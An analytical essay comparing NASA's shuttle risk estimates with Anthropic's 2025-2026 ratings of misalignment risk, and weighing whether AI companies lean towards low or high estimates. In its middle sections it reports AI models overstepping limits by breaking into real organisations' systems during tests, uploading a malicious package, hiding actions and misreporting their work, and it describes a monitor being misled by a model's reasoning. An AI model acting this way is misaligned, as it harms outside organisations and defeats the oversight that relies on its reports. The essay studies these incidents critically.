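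NASA had a reason to distrust such calculations. Jones writes that an analysis during the Apollo programme had put the chance of success below 5%, and NASA then landed six crews on the Moon. Paté-Cornell and Dillon agree that the Apollo estimates were far too pessimistic, because the analysts had used cautious failure rates for each part instead of average ones. Silveira told investigators that the results were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study". He also objected that estimates based on 1,903 earlier solid-rocket launches did not account for better designs and the extra safety margins on rockets that carry people.

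Those are fair arguments for adjusting the historical failure rate, but they hardly justify cutting it a thousandfold. NASA also dismissed the failures of uncrewed rockets as irrelevant while, as Feynman noticed, appealing to its past success with crewed ones. This selective use of history looks like motivated reasoning.

### Worn seals and cracked blades

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each shuttle booster, and their failure destroyed *Challenger*. After several earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas had eroded the O-rings or blown past them. Those shuttles had come back safely, and officials took that as evidence that the next one would too.

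When NASA officials considered whether *Challenger* was safe to fly, they noted that erosion on an earlier flight had reached only a third of an O-ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only after being cut a full radius deep, so the officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but the beam wasn't designed to crack, and the builders don't know how deep the next crack will be.

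NASA's standards for the main engines slipped in a similar way. Originally, it approved a part for a given running time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing. Then turbine blades cracked, and inspectors found one crack after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made that the limit. Officials also argued that a crack didn't count as a failure unless the blade broke, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman thought such changes, each backed by an apparently logical argument, let NASA certify flights in time for the launch schedule.

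### The arithmetic of rare failures

The shuttle had flown successfully 24 times before *Challenger*'s last launch, according to the National Research Council. Its full record, from 1981 to 2011, was 133 successes and two losses. The second loss was *Columbia* in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing. The table gives the probability of each record at different levels of risk, assuming the same risk on every flight.

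| True risk per flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 0.00009% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 39% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | Over 99.9% |

The 24 successful flights were weak evidence of safety. The chance of 24 successes in a row was 99.98% at the managers' level of risk and about 79% at the engineers', a ratio of only about 1.3. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights, all successful, to rule out a risk above 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence from the flight record alone.

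Two losses are much more informative. The 135 flights form 9,045 possible pairs (135 × 134 / 2). If the risk per flight were 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing both flights in a given pair would be 1 in 10 billion, so the chance of two or more losses would be about one in a million. If the risk were 1 in 100, the chance of no losses would be 26% (0.99^135) and the chance of exactly one would be 35% (135 × 0.01 × 0.99^134), which leaves 39% for two or more.

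There was reason to doubt the managers' figure before the *Challenger* disaster. Partial failures such as eroded seals happen more often than disasters, so they reveal a high risk sooner. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite an analysis by Kaplan which found that the near-misses before *Challenger* could have indicated a much higher probability of failure.

### Looking back from 2011

In 2011 NASA estimated the risk of earlier shuttle flights, using a model that included lessons from both accidents. The estimates, which Benjamin and colleagues reproduce, were 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 10 for some of the flights that followed. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, reports that the risk did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. Officials may nevertheless have become more confident after each safe return.

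If NASA's later model is right, the engineers were also too optimistic, by a factor of about ten. We can't tell from the early flights whether it is, because the chance of 24 successes followed by a loss is about 0.8% whether the risk per flight is 1 in 10 (0.9^24 × 0.1) or 1 in 100 (0.99^24 × 0.01).

John Shannon, the shuttle programme's manager in 2011, said of the early risk that "there was no way to know at the time" (Pearlman, 2011, *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*). He was partly right, since Benjamin and colleagues calculate that the real risk just before the *Challenger* accident was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found. But if the real risk was 1 in 10, that analysis would still have given about 1 in 50, which is 2,000 times the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000.

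### Desire and its rivals

Jones writes that NASA "began to confuse desire with reality" when it estimated the shuttle's risk. Other explanations each fit part of the record.

Poor methods can make estimates too optimistic even when desire plays no part. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that risk analyses usually describe a mature vehicle, so new launchers fail more often in their early flights than the analyses predict. Nuclear power has had a similar problem: an early study of American reactors predicted one core meltdown per 20,000 years of operation, while Benjamin and colleagues put the worldwide rate at about one per 5,000. Errors of this size could explain the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, but not the estimate of 1 in 100,000 that NASA reached by setting the failure data aside.

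NASA adopted better methods after *Challenger*, and its estimates became far more realistic, though they later grew more optimistic. The New York Times (2005) reported that officials put the risk of failure at 1 in 50 when flights resumed in 1988, then at 1 in 145, 1 in 161 and, by 1998, 1 in 254. Some of this improvement was real, because NASA had fixed known faults. But Benjamin and colleagues report that, at about the time of the most optimistic estimate, a change in how NASA applied the tank's foam unexpectedly raised the risk by about 80%.

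Feynman suggested that managers either gave their figure to impress the government and secure funding, or sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers. The Rogers Commission did find serious failures of communication, but warnings about the seals still reached the top of the agency. According to slides from NASA (2021), a 54-page presentation on the O-rings at its headquarters in August 1985, five months before the accident, warned that the backup seal might not hold. NASA also had the historical booster failure rate, since it had overruled a study containing it. Managers may still not have grasped how likely the seals were to destroy a shuttle.

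The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct but concluded that there had been none. As Jones summarises her work, managers followed the agency's rules and formally accepted the O-ring problem as a known risk. Each flight with some erosion made the next one seem normal, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". Engineers took part in it too, and newcomers could have learned to accept the damage without any personal wish to launch. Normalization explains the O-ring decisions better than it explains the managers' risk estimate. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that people were casually quoting risks of 1 in 100,000 or even 1 in a million within a few years of Apollo, before there were any worn shuttle seals to get used to.

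Vaughan's account is also compatible with desirability bias. She described a "culture of production" in which schedules and costs competed with safety. People who badly want to launch may be quicker to decide that a worn seal is normal.

NASA's need for funding gave it a motive to report less risk than it believed there was. The shuttle was unpopular and often at risk of cancellation, and according to Jones, NASA greatly exaggerated how often the shuttle would fly and how much money it would save, so it could have exaggerated the shuttle's safety too. On the other hand, NASA put a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, aboard *Challenger*, which would have been an extraordinary gamble for managers who privately thought the risk was 1 in 100. Key decision-makers also defended accepting the O-ring risk after the accident, although people facing blame for seven deaths would have reason to do that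 whatever they had believed.

The desire to launch did not lower standards in every part of the shuttle program. An independent group tested the flight software the way a suspicious customer would, and Feynman found no sign in the software work of the gradual self-deception he saw with the boosters and engines. The software teams worked for the same agency under the same launch schedule, so the way people checked the work must also have mattered.

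The shuttle record can't show whether desire or something else lowered managers' estimates of the risk of failure. Managers probably had a greater stake in the launch schedule than engineers did, but they were also further from the hardware and had to defend the programme to Congress. Any of these differences could have lowered their estimates, and similar differences could explain a disagreement between staff and leaders at an AI company. Nobody recorded what the managers privately believed. Investigators also studied NASA's estimates because a shuttle had exploded, and organisations that were just as overconfident but avoided an accident by luck are rarely investigated as closely.

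## Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk, October 2025 to November 2026

Anthropic states its risks in words, whereas NASA's managers gave a number for the risk of losing a shuttle, which let Feynman show how far it was from the record of rocket failures. Between October 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in its own Claude models at least eight times, the longest such series any AI developer has published. In the same period it had to explain why some of its models had broken into real organisations' computers, and within six weeks it replaced its first explanation with a harsher one.

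### Eight ratings in thirteen months

| Date | Document | Rating | Reason or evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on Claude Opus 4 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" | Tests, monitoring and experience with similar models |
| February 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" | Review of eight ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe |
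| February 2026 | Risk report on all the company's models | "Very low" | No sign of dangerous, consistently pursued goals |
| April 2026 | Update for Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" | Some misbehaviour to finish hard tasks, which Anthropic thought added little risk |
| June 2026 | System card for Claude Mythos 5 | "Very low" | Summary said "low" until a correction on 25 June |
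| August 2026 | Risk report on all the company's models | "Low" | More uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests |
| September 2026 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.1 | "Low rather than very low" | Same as in August |
| November 2026 | Assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 | "Low" | Far fewer sandbox violations than Mythos 5, but more suspicion of being tested |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first report in the series, a pilot, as practice for duties that Anthropic's policy would impose only once its models became more capable. In it, Anthropic reported strong reassurance against harms that would require a model to work reliably and undetected for a long time, and less reassurance about other routes to harm. Anthropic used almost the same wording for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On its contents page, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from the same month lists the absence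 of "dangerous coherent misaligned goals" as a finding.

By April 2026 the risk had risen, but Anthropic's main label for it had not changed. Anthropic had seen earlier versions of Mythos Preview take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks and, in rare cases, hide what they were doing. It did not think this behavior made seriously harmful actions much more likely.

In June, the system card for Mythos 5 listed the risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed section. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low". The mismatch was probably a slip, but because neither rating was tied to a number, readers could not have known which one was wrong. Seven weeks after the correction, the company raised its rating to "low".

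In August Anthropic attributed the rise to incidents in cybersecurity tests but said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic kept the higher rating in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, attributing it to increased uncertainty. The November rating comes from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

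These ratings differ in the models they cover and the way they describe the risk. The pilot covered models that were publicly available in the summer of 2025, while the August report also covered an unreleased "Model 2". The February risk report called the danger "sabotage", and the September system card called it "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A change in a rating's wording can therefore reflect a new model, a new definition or a change in Anthropic's view of the risk.

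### Two accounts of the same break-ins

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own test records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In each test, the model had to find secret data on another computer in a fictional scenario. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

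On 9 September Anthropic published a much longer assessment. The table sets the two accounts side by side.

| Question | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| What mainly went wrong? | "Closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" | Misalignment: biased reasoning and recklessness, in tests that should have been offline |
| Did Mythos 5 think it was in a simulation? | Yes | It kept stating so, but its reasoning was biased towards that conclusion |
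| Why did one research model stop attacking? | It realised that the target was real | The same, but possibly by luck, since it carried on in most reruns |
| How many incidents were there? | Three | Four |

Anthropic described the incidents as a failure of operations and of the harness, the software that runs a model during a test. This placed most of the blame on the set-up rather than the models.

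The July account already contained most of the damaging facts. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and 15 real systems had run it. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. Anthropic conceded in July that this conduct fell "short of ideal behavior". It also reported that Opus 4.7 had kept attacking a company after recognising it as real. The main change by September was in the judgment of these facts. Company-sponsored drug trials show a similar gap between results and conclusions.

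In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic blamed both its security and the models. It named "motivated reasoning" as one of the models' failings but wrote only that they "may have" interpreted the evidence to suit their belief.

By September, Anthropic's researchers had run experiments in which they restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

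The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to take the outputs as signs of a real system. The comparison resembles the lawsuit experiments, in which people read the same testimony with and without a side to argue for. It is harder to interpret, though, because the earlier context presumably included the false statement that there was no internet access, and some of the difference could be a reasonable response to that statement.

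### Haste and the models' own words

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, identified the three incidents the next day and published its account six days later. It later said that its early analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly, and that it regretted being so sure what the models believed when its only evidence was the models' own statements.

Reliance on the models' own words explains the lenient mistakes better than haste does, because haste makes mistakes more likely but not more lenient. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, so an investigator who took this at face value would see an honest misunderstanding. In July Anthropic also accepted Opus 4.7's statement that its target was real, even though this made the model look worse. Investigators swayed by desire might have believed only the statements that excused the models.

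An automated monitor made a similar mistake. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents, and those that read models' reasoning after the fact caught all but the one involving Mythos 5. In that case, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. A monitor has no financial stake in Anthropic, so people could have made the same error without wanting a lenient verdict.

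Desirability bias is more plausible in other parts of the July account. Anthropic noted that a human participant would probably have realized, from the trouble Mythos 5 had to go to, that this was no longer just a test, yet it still called the models' belief in a simulation "arguably" reasonable. The sentence blaming operations also appears in a list of differences between Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's. Some of those differences were real, since OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape while Claude used a connection that was already open. Still, loyalty to one's own company would be most likely to affect a judgment when comparing it with a rival.

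### Evidence that nobody had looked at

The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, before either of the February reports. The earliest of the other three dated from April. Anthropic's July search, which relied on AI agents, missed the January incident, and staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic therefore wrote several "very low" ratings while its own records or its testing partner's contained contrary evidence that no one had read.

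The argument for a low rating depends on the company noticing misaligned behaviour. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI blogger thezvi, the first claim in the August version of the argument is that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding such behaviour. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. But the models in the four incidents never tried to hide what they did, and the company still overlooked the January incident for about seven months.

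The blogger asks whether Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved. He or she overstates the case by treating all 141,006 test runs in the July search as having open internet access, when Anthropic said only that Claude could have obtained it in those runs. The question is still fair, since even METR (2026) drew some of its confidence in its review of the Opus 4.6 report from the weeks of public use that had passed without a major incident.

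Anthropic's answer is that it had been monitoring its internal coding agents. In August it wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those that outside partners ran. It usually reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. The September search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no further incident as serious as the four.

The company's pre-release checks missed misalignment this severe for a different reason, which is that Anthropic had never set a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within its proper limits. Testers can't try every situation, and they could have failed to think of this one without any motive to overlook it.

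A larger oversight concerned biological weapons. For eleven months, Anthropic ran its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors converse with its models, without the filters that block help with such weapons. The company admitted in August that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". According to The Next Web, the company now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of the "very low" it published then. The correction reflects this omission, since the company's review of the conversations found no clearly concerning misuse.

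People can also avoid unwelcome evidence by dismissing warnings. Anthropic automatically checks the exercises it trains its models on, because an exercise that a model can pass by cheating may teach it to cheat. Anthropic found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed exercises in use for longer. In spring 2026 the company was producing exercises faster than its systems could vet them. Reviewers might dismiss a correct warning because they want training to continue, or because they have already seen dozens of false alarms that day. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how often reviewers made the opposite mistake and removed a sound exercise, which Anthropic does not report.

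### Corrections that point the same way

If Anthropic's errors were random, its corrections should sometimes make its models look safer. Apart from the June change to the Mythos 5 summary, which looks clerical, its main corrections made them look less safe. Anthropic judged the models' conduct more harshly in September than in July, found another incident, and raised its February rating for biological weapons. Three independent corrections, each equally likely to go either way, would all go in this direction one time in eight. These three are weaker evidence than that, because two came from one investigation and a search for break-ins can only add to the count. They suggest some overoptimism but don't show its cause.

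Several of Anthropic's actions are evidence against bias. The company searched for incidents after OpenAI's disclosure. The two victims it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, so it might have been able to keep those intrusions secret. It published the transcript of the most alarming case and later corrected its account in public. Outsiders had some influence on that correction. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office, which had first demanded information on 10 August, asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

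Disclosing the incidents is better evidence against strategic reporting than against desirability bias. A company that wanted to mislead people about its models would have had good reason to stay silent, but one that sincerely believed the incidents were mostly an operational mistake could publish them, and might do so quickly.

Raising the rating while standing by the arguments for the lower one can be reasonable. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.01% if the arguments are sound and 1% if they contain a serious flaw. If the chance of such a flaw is 1%, the overall risk is about 0.02% (0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 1%). If the incidents raise that chance to 10%, the overall risk rises to about 0.11%, more than five times as high, even though the arguments are still 90% likely to be sound.

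If Anthropic reasoned this way, its earlier ratings were too low partly because it was too sure of its arguments. The finance chiefs made a similar mistake when they gave overly narrow ranges for the stock market, though they were not too optimistic on average.

The decision to raise the rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides, according to a review that Anthropic published with the August report. A copy of Mythos 5 with access to internal messages and documents wrote the review. It described the misalignment section as candid and largely faithful, but judged one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and wrote that it would have been worth addressing with more time. Less than four weeks later, the company documented biased reasoning by the same model, so the review may be unreliable. If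 it is right about the dispute, though, informed people at Anthropic could defend either rating, and a preference could have decided which one the company chose.

A higher rating doesn't rule out a remaining bias either. The football fans in the season-long study learned which weeks their team was likely to do badly but still expected too many wins. Anthropic could likewise have been right to raise its rating but not raised it enough.

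### What "very low" leaves open

"Very low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. A forecast of one in a million would almost certainly have been wrong if a catastrophe followed, but a company that had said "very low" could reply that it meant something like 2%, and that events with that probability sometimes happen.

This freedom lets people's desires influence their judgment, as in Kunda's example of the 60% chance. Two Anthropic employees who both put the risk at 0.5% could have sincerely argued for different ratings in August. Readers have the same freedom when they interpret a rating. A business that wants to use the model may reasonably read "low" as permission to use it, while a critic may just as reasonably read it as an admission that there is some risk.

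A broad category can also hide a rise in risk. If "very low" covers everything below 1%, the risk could grow ninetyfold, from 0.01% to 0.9%, without a change of label. Anthropic's April wording, "very low, but higher than for previous models", gave the direction of the change but not its size.

Using words instead of numbers also makes it hard to check the reasoning behind a rating. In thezvi's account of the August argument, Anthropic divides the risk into parts and treats most of them as the product of the chance that a kind of misalignment occurs, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm the company would fail to prevent. Suppose both the chance and the unprevented share are "low". If "low" means 10%, their product is 1%. If it means 1%, their product is 0.01%, a hundred times less.

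Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately created misalignment as "low", and the blogger also points out that the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts. On that reading, "low" was the lowest overall rating the company could have given in August, even without the incidents. If Anthropic had used numbers, its staff would probably have caught this before publication.

### How little a quiet year proves

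Suppose "very low" means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year, and a critic thinks the true figure is 1%. The probability of a year without a catastrophe is 99.9% if the company is right and 99% if the critic is right. An observer who initially thinks the two are equally likely to be right should be 50.2% confident in the company after one such year (0.999 / (0.999 + 0.99)). Reaching 75% confidence on this evidence alone would take about 121 years without a catastrophe. If the critic instead put the risk at 10% a year, one year without a catastrophe would still raise the observer's confidence in the company only to 52.6%.

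This test is weakened further by how Anthropic defines the risk, which is in terms of misaligned actions that "irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe". A model might, for example, tamper with safety research so that a more dangerous successor passes its tests years later. The year of the tampering would look uneventful to everyone, even though the harmful act had already taken place.

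Break-ins are more informative because they happen often enough to be counted, as O-ring damage did before *Challenger*. NASA's officials found each safe return reassuring, whereas Anthropic raised its rating even though none of the incidents caused a catastrophe. It is unclear how much the rating should have risen, because nobody knows how often a model that attacks the wrong company would also do something irreversible.

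Anthropic has measured how often the smaller failures occur. In a simulated version of the cybersecurity exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If staff had written down their forecasts of these rates before running the test, anyone could have scored them the same week.

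## Whether AI companies gain from low risk estimates or from high ones

Anthropic's decision to raise its misalignment rating in August 2026 looks like an admission against its own interest only if the company gains from a low rating. AI developers might prefer a high rating, because a system that seems dangerous attracts attention and seems powerful. Any desirability bias would then push their estimates up, or the motives for high and low ratings might cancel out. Managers who forecast their company's profits have similarly mixed motives, and some deliberately publish low forecasts.

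### What each answer is worth

A low risk estimate lets a developer release a model on schedule and start earning from it. It also gives regulators less reason to intervene and lets staff feel that their work is harmless. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. They argue that a developer that slows down for safety is alone in losing ground to competitors, while society as a whole benefits. The experts rated developers of general-purpose AI as moderately to highly vulnerable to most AI risks, mainly through lawsuits, regulation and damaged reputations. They rated users and the public as highly to extremely vulnerable, so a developer would bear only part of the harm from a disaster.

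Companies can also gain from high risk estimates, because calling a model dangerous can advertise it. If a company announces that its model is alarmingly good at finding security flaws, customers learn that it programs very well. Misalignment is much less effective as advertising, since few customers would pay extra for a model that lies about what it has done. A developer would probably profit most from saying that its model is powerful enough to be dangerous and also behaves well.

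Alarm could also lead to rules that favour large companies, which can afford safety tests and licences that would ruin a small competitor. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez worried about AI companies "capturing regulation for their benefit". Mistral, a French company whose models anyone can download and modify, objected to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Mistral also had its own reason to object, because it had just received a failing safety grade.

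But rules can hurt the leading companies too. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. A company that stirred up alarm to burden its competitors would run a considerable risk of harming itself.

Safety researchers have a stake in high risk estimates, because their jobs depend on employers taking the danger seriously, while the engineers who build the models have a stake in low ones. But safety researchers don't necessarily benefit from the highest possible estimate, since declaring their company's models uncontrollable might shut down the products that fund their salaries. It would suit them best if the risk were serious and they had it under control. Anthropic's phrase from February 2026, "very low but not negligible", is roughly what such a team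 would like to write, though an unbiased team would also write it if it were true.

AI companies may have less to lose than before from rating their systems as high-risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* covers a July 2026 report by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The report's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. A company that no longer has to pause when it finds a high risk has less reason to avoid finding one, so its ratings could become more honest.

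### Today's model and future AI

Some heads of AI companies have given higher estimates of the danger from AI in general than public forecasters have. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 10–25% in interviews, while continuing to build the technology. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at about 3%. The definitions may differ, but simple wishful thinking would lead people with such a large stake in AI to give lower estimates than the forecasters.

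A developer can sincerely give a low risk estimate for its current model and a high one for future AI. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% this year and doubles every year as models improve. The chance of at least one catastrophe over eight years would then be about 23%.

A developer would also gain most from estimating that its current model poses little risk and that future models pose a high one. The low estimate lets it release the current model, and the high one makes the company look powerful and far-sighted without delaying any product. The high estimate can even justify continuing the work, if staff believe that someone will build dangerous AI anyway and that a careful company should do it first. Developers could therefore publish the same two estimates whether they are honest, wishful or cynical.

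People with similar stakes in AI also give very different estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the risk below 0.01%. That is at least a thousand times lower than the other executives' figures. He presumably had much the same reasons as they did for wanting AI to succeed, so something else must explain most of the disagreement.

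### Who joins and who leaves

People who think AI is too dangerous may avoid working for an AI company, but others join because they are worried. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern of Meta, Google and Twitter hiring idealistic people to build safeguards into their products. Such people probably start out more concerned than the average engineer.

When employees leave a company, its average risk estimate can change even if nobody changes their mind. In 2024, VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* noted the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, joint leaders of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. If two people in a team of ten put a risk at 20% and the other eight put it at 1%, the average is 4.8%. When the two worried people leave, the average drops to 1%, and an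 outsider might mistake this for growing complacency.

Outsiders also hear only some of the staff's views. According to Platformer, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in a 2024 open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

Selection can greatly affect a group's risk estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced considerably between the surveys, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend. A tenfold gap between a company's staff and its critics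 could also come from selection, so it wouldn't prove desirability bias.

### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, presents the answers of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those contacted. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both industry and academia. If a stake in AI lowered people's estimates of its danger, the industry median should have been lower. However, people tend to answer in round numbers, so equal medians could hide a modest difference. "Industry" also covers many companies that don't build the most advanced models.

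For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that people generally overstate catastrophic AI risks. Industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57. One would expect this order if each group's stake influenced its answers.

Judging from the published percentages and averages, the survey had only about 14 industry respondents and 7 or 8 safety researchers, so the small gap between industry and academia could easily be chance. Industry staff were slightly less likely than academics to agree that safety work often wastes time, or that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. A general wish to play down the danger would have made them more likely to agree.

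The safety researchers clearly differed from both groups, but most of them came from a single AI safety fellowship. Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about safety research, and suggests that better explanations would help. But some people may know little about it because they avoid reading about dangers they would rather not believe in.

A 2022 forecasting tournament included people whose careers did not depend on AI. Its 169 participants included specialists in several kinds of catastrophe, as well as superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the superforecasters put it at about 0.4%. One possible explanation is that specialists exaggerate the danger because their jobs depend on it.

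Later results favour another explanation, that the specialists knew more about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. Four were about how well AI would do on tests, including whether it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to what happened on these four, and domain experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI's progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more.

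This doesn't prove the specialists were right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people with better scores were as worried about long-term risks as people with worse ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a newer panel in May and June 2026, and experts weren't always more pessimistic than superforecasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. If experts exaggerated to protect their careers, they should have given a higher figure than superforecasters here too.

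Surveys' estimates of the risk of catastrophe are hard to compare because they define catastrophe very differently. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions, but a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as one. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of humanity a 1% chance by 2030 if AI advanced rapidly and 0.08% if it advanced slowly.

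These surveys measured staff opinions about AI in general, where it is least clear whether a developer gains from low or high risk estimates. None of them included a question about the current model of the respondent's own company.

### Worried staff at Anthropic and OpenAI

The news report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. According to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some think researchers can fix the problem, and others want to stop training new models altogether.

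If owning shares made people complacent, we would expect the opposite. But worried employees have the most reason to talk to a reporter, and "many" could mean fifty people or most of the staff. The report can establish that some employees at both companies are seriously alarmed, but not what a typical employee believes.

Researchers and other employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were. NASA's managers and engineers were similarly divided over the space shuttle. AI executives, however, sound alarmed in public. Altman has praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Amodei has written about controlling its pace.

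Staff and executives may therefore disagree more about how much risk to accept than about how large the risk is. An executive who thinks a model is dangerous might still release it because they believe a competitor would otherwise release something worse. That decision could be bad even if the executive's forecast of the risk is unbiased.

In response to the criticism, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

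### The release OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the company's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

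The cancellation shows that a company's staff can find against their own product. But a bias that lowers every estimate would still let them catch the worst models. Suppose a company blocks any model whose risk it puts above 1%, and its staff estimate risk at half its real level. They would put a real risk of 4% at 2%, and the company would block the model. They would put a real risk of 1.5% at 0.75%, and the company would sell the model. The bias would lead to wrong decisions in close cases like the second, which outsiders rarely hear about.

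The safety of GPT-6.1 Astra may not have been hard to judge, because OpenAI could compare its test results directly with those of the previous model. But that comparison is reassuring only to the extent that the previous model was safe. Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September about reports that GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, was harder to audit and more prone to deception. If those reports were right, a new model could match it and still be unsafe.

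OpenAI's incentives had also changed since the start of the year. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and it had since disclosed that other agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before the announcement, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after it. Under that scrutiny, a release that went wrong might have harmed OpenAI more than a delay would. Its incentives may have favoured caution, at least for a while, so the decision to delay is weaker evidence of resistance to bias than it first appears.

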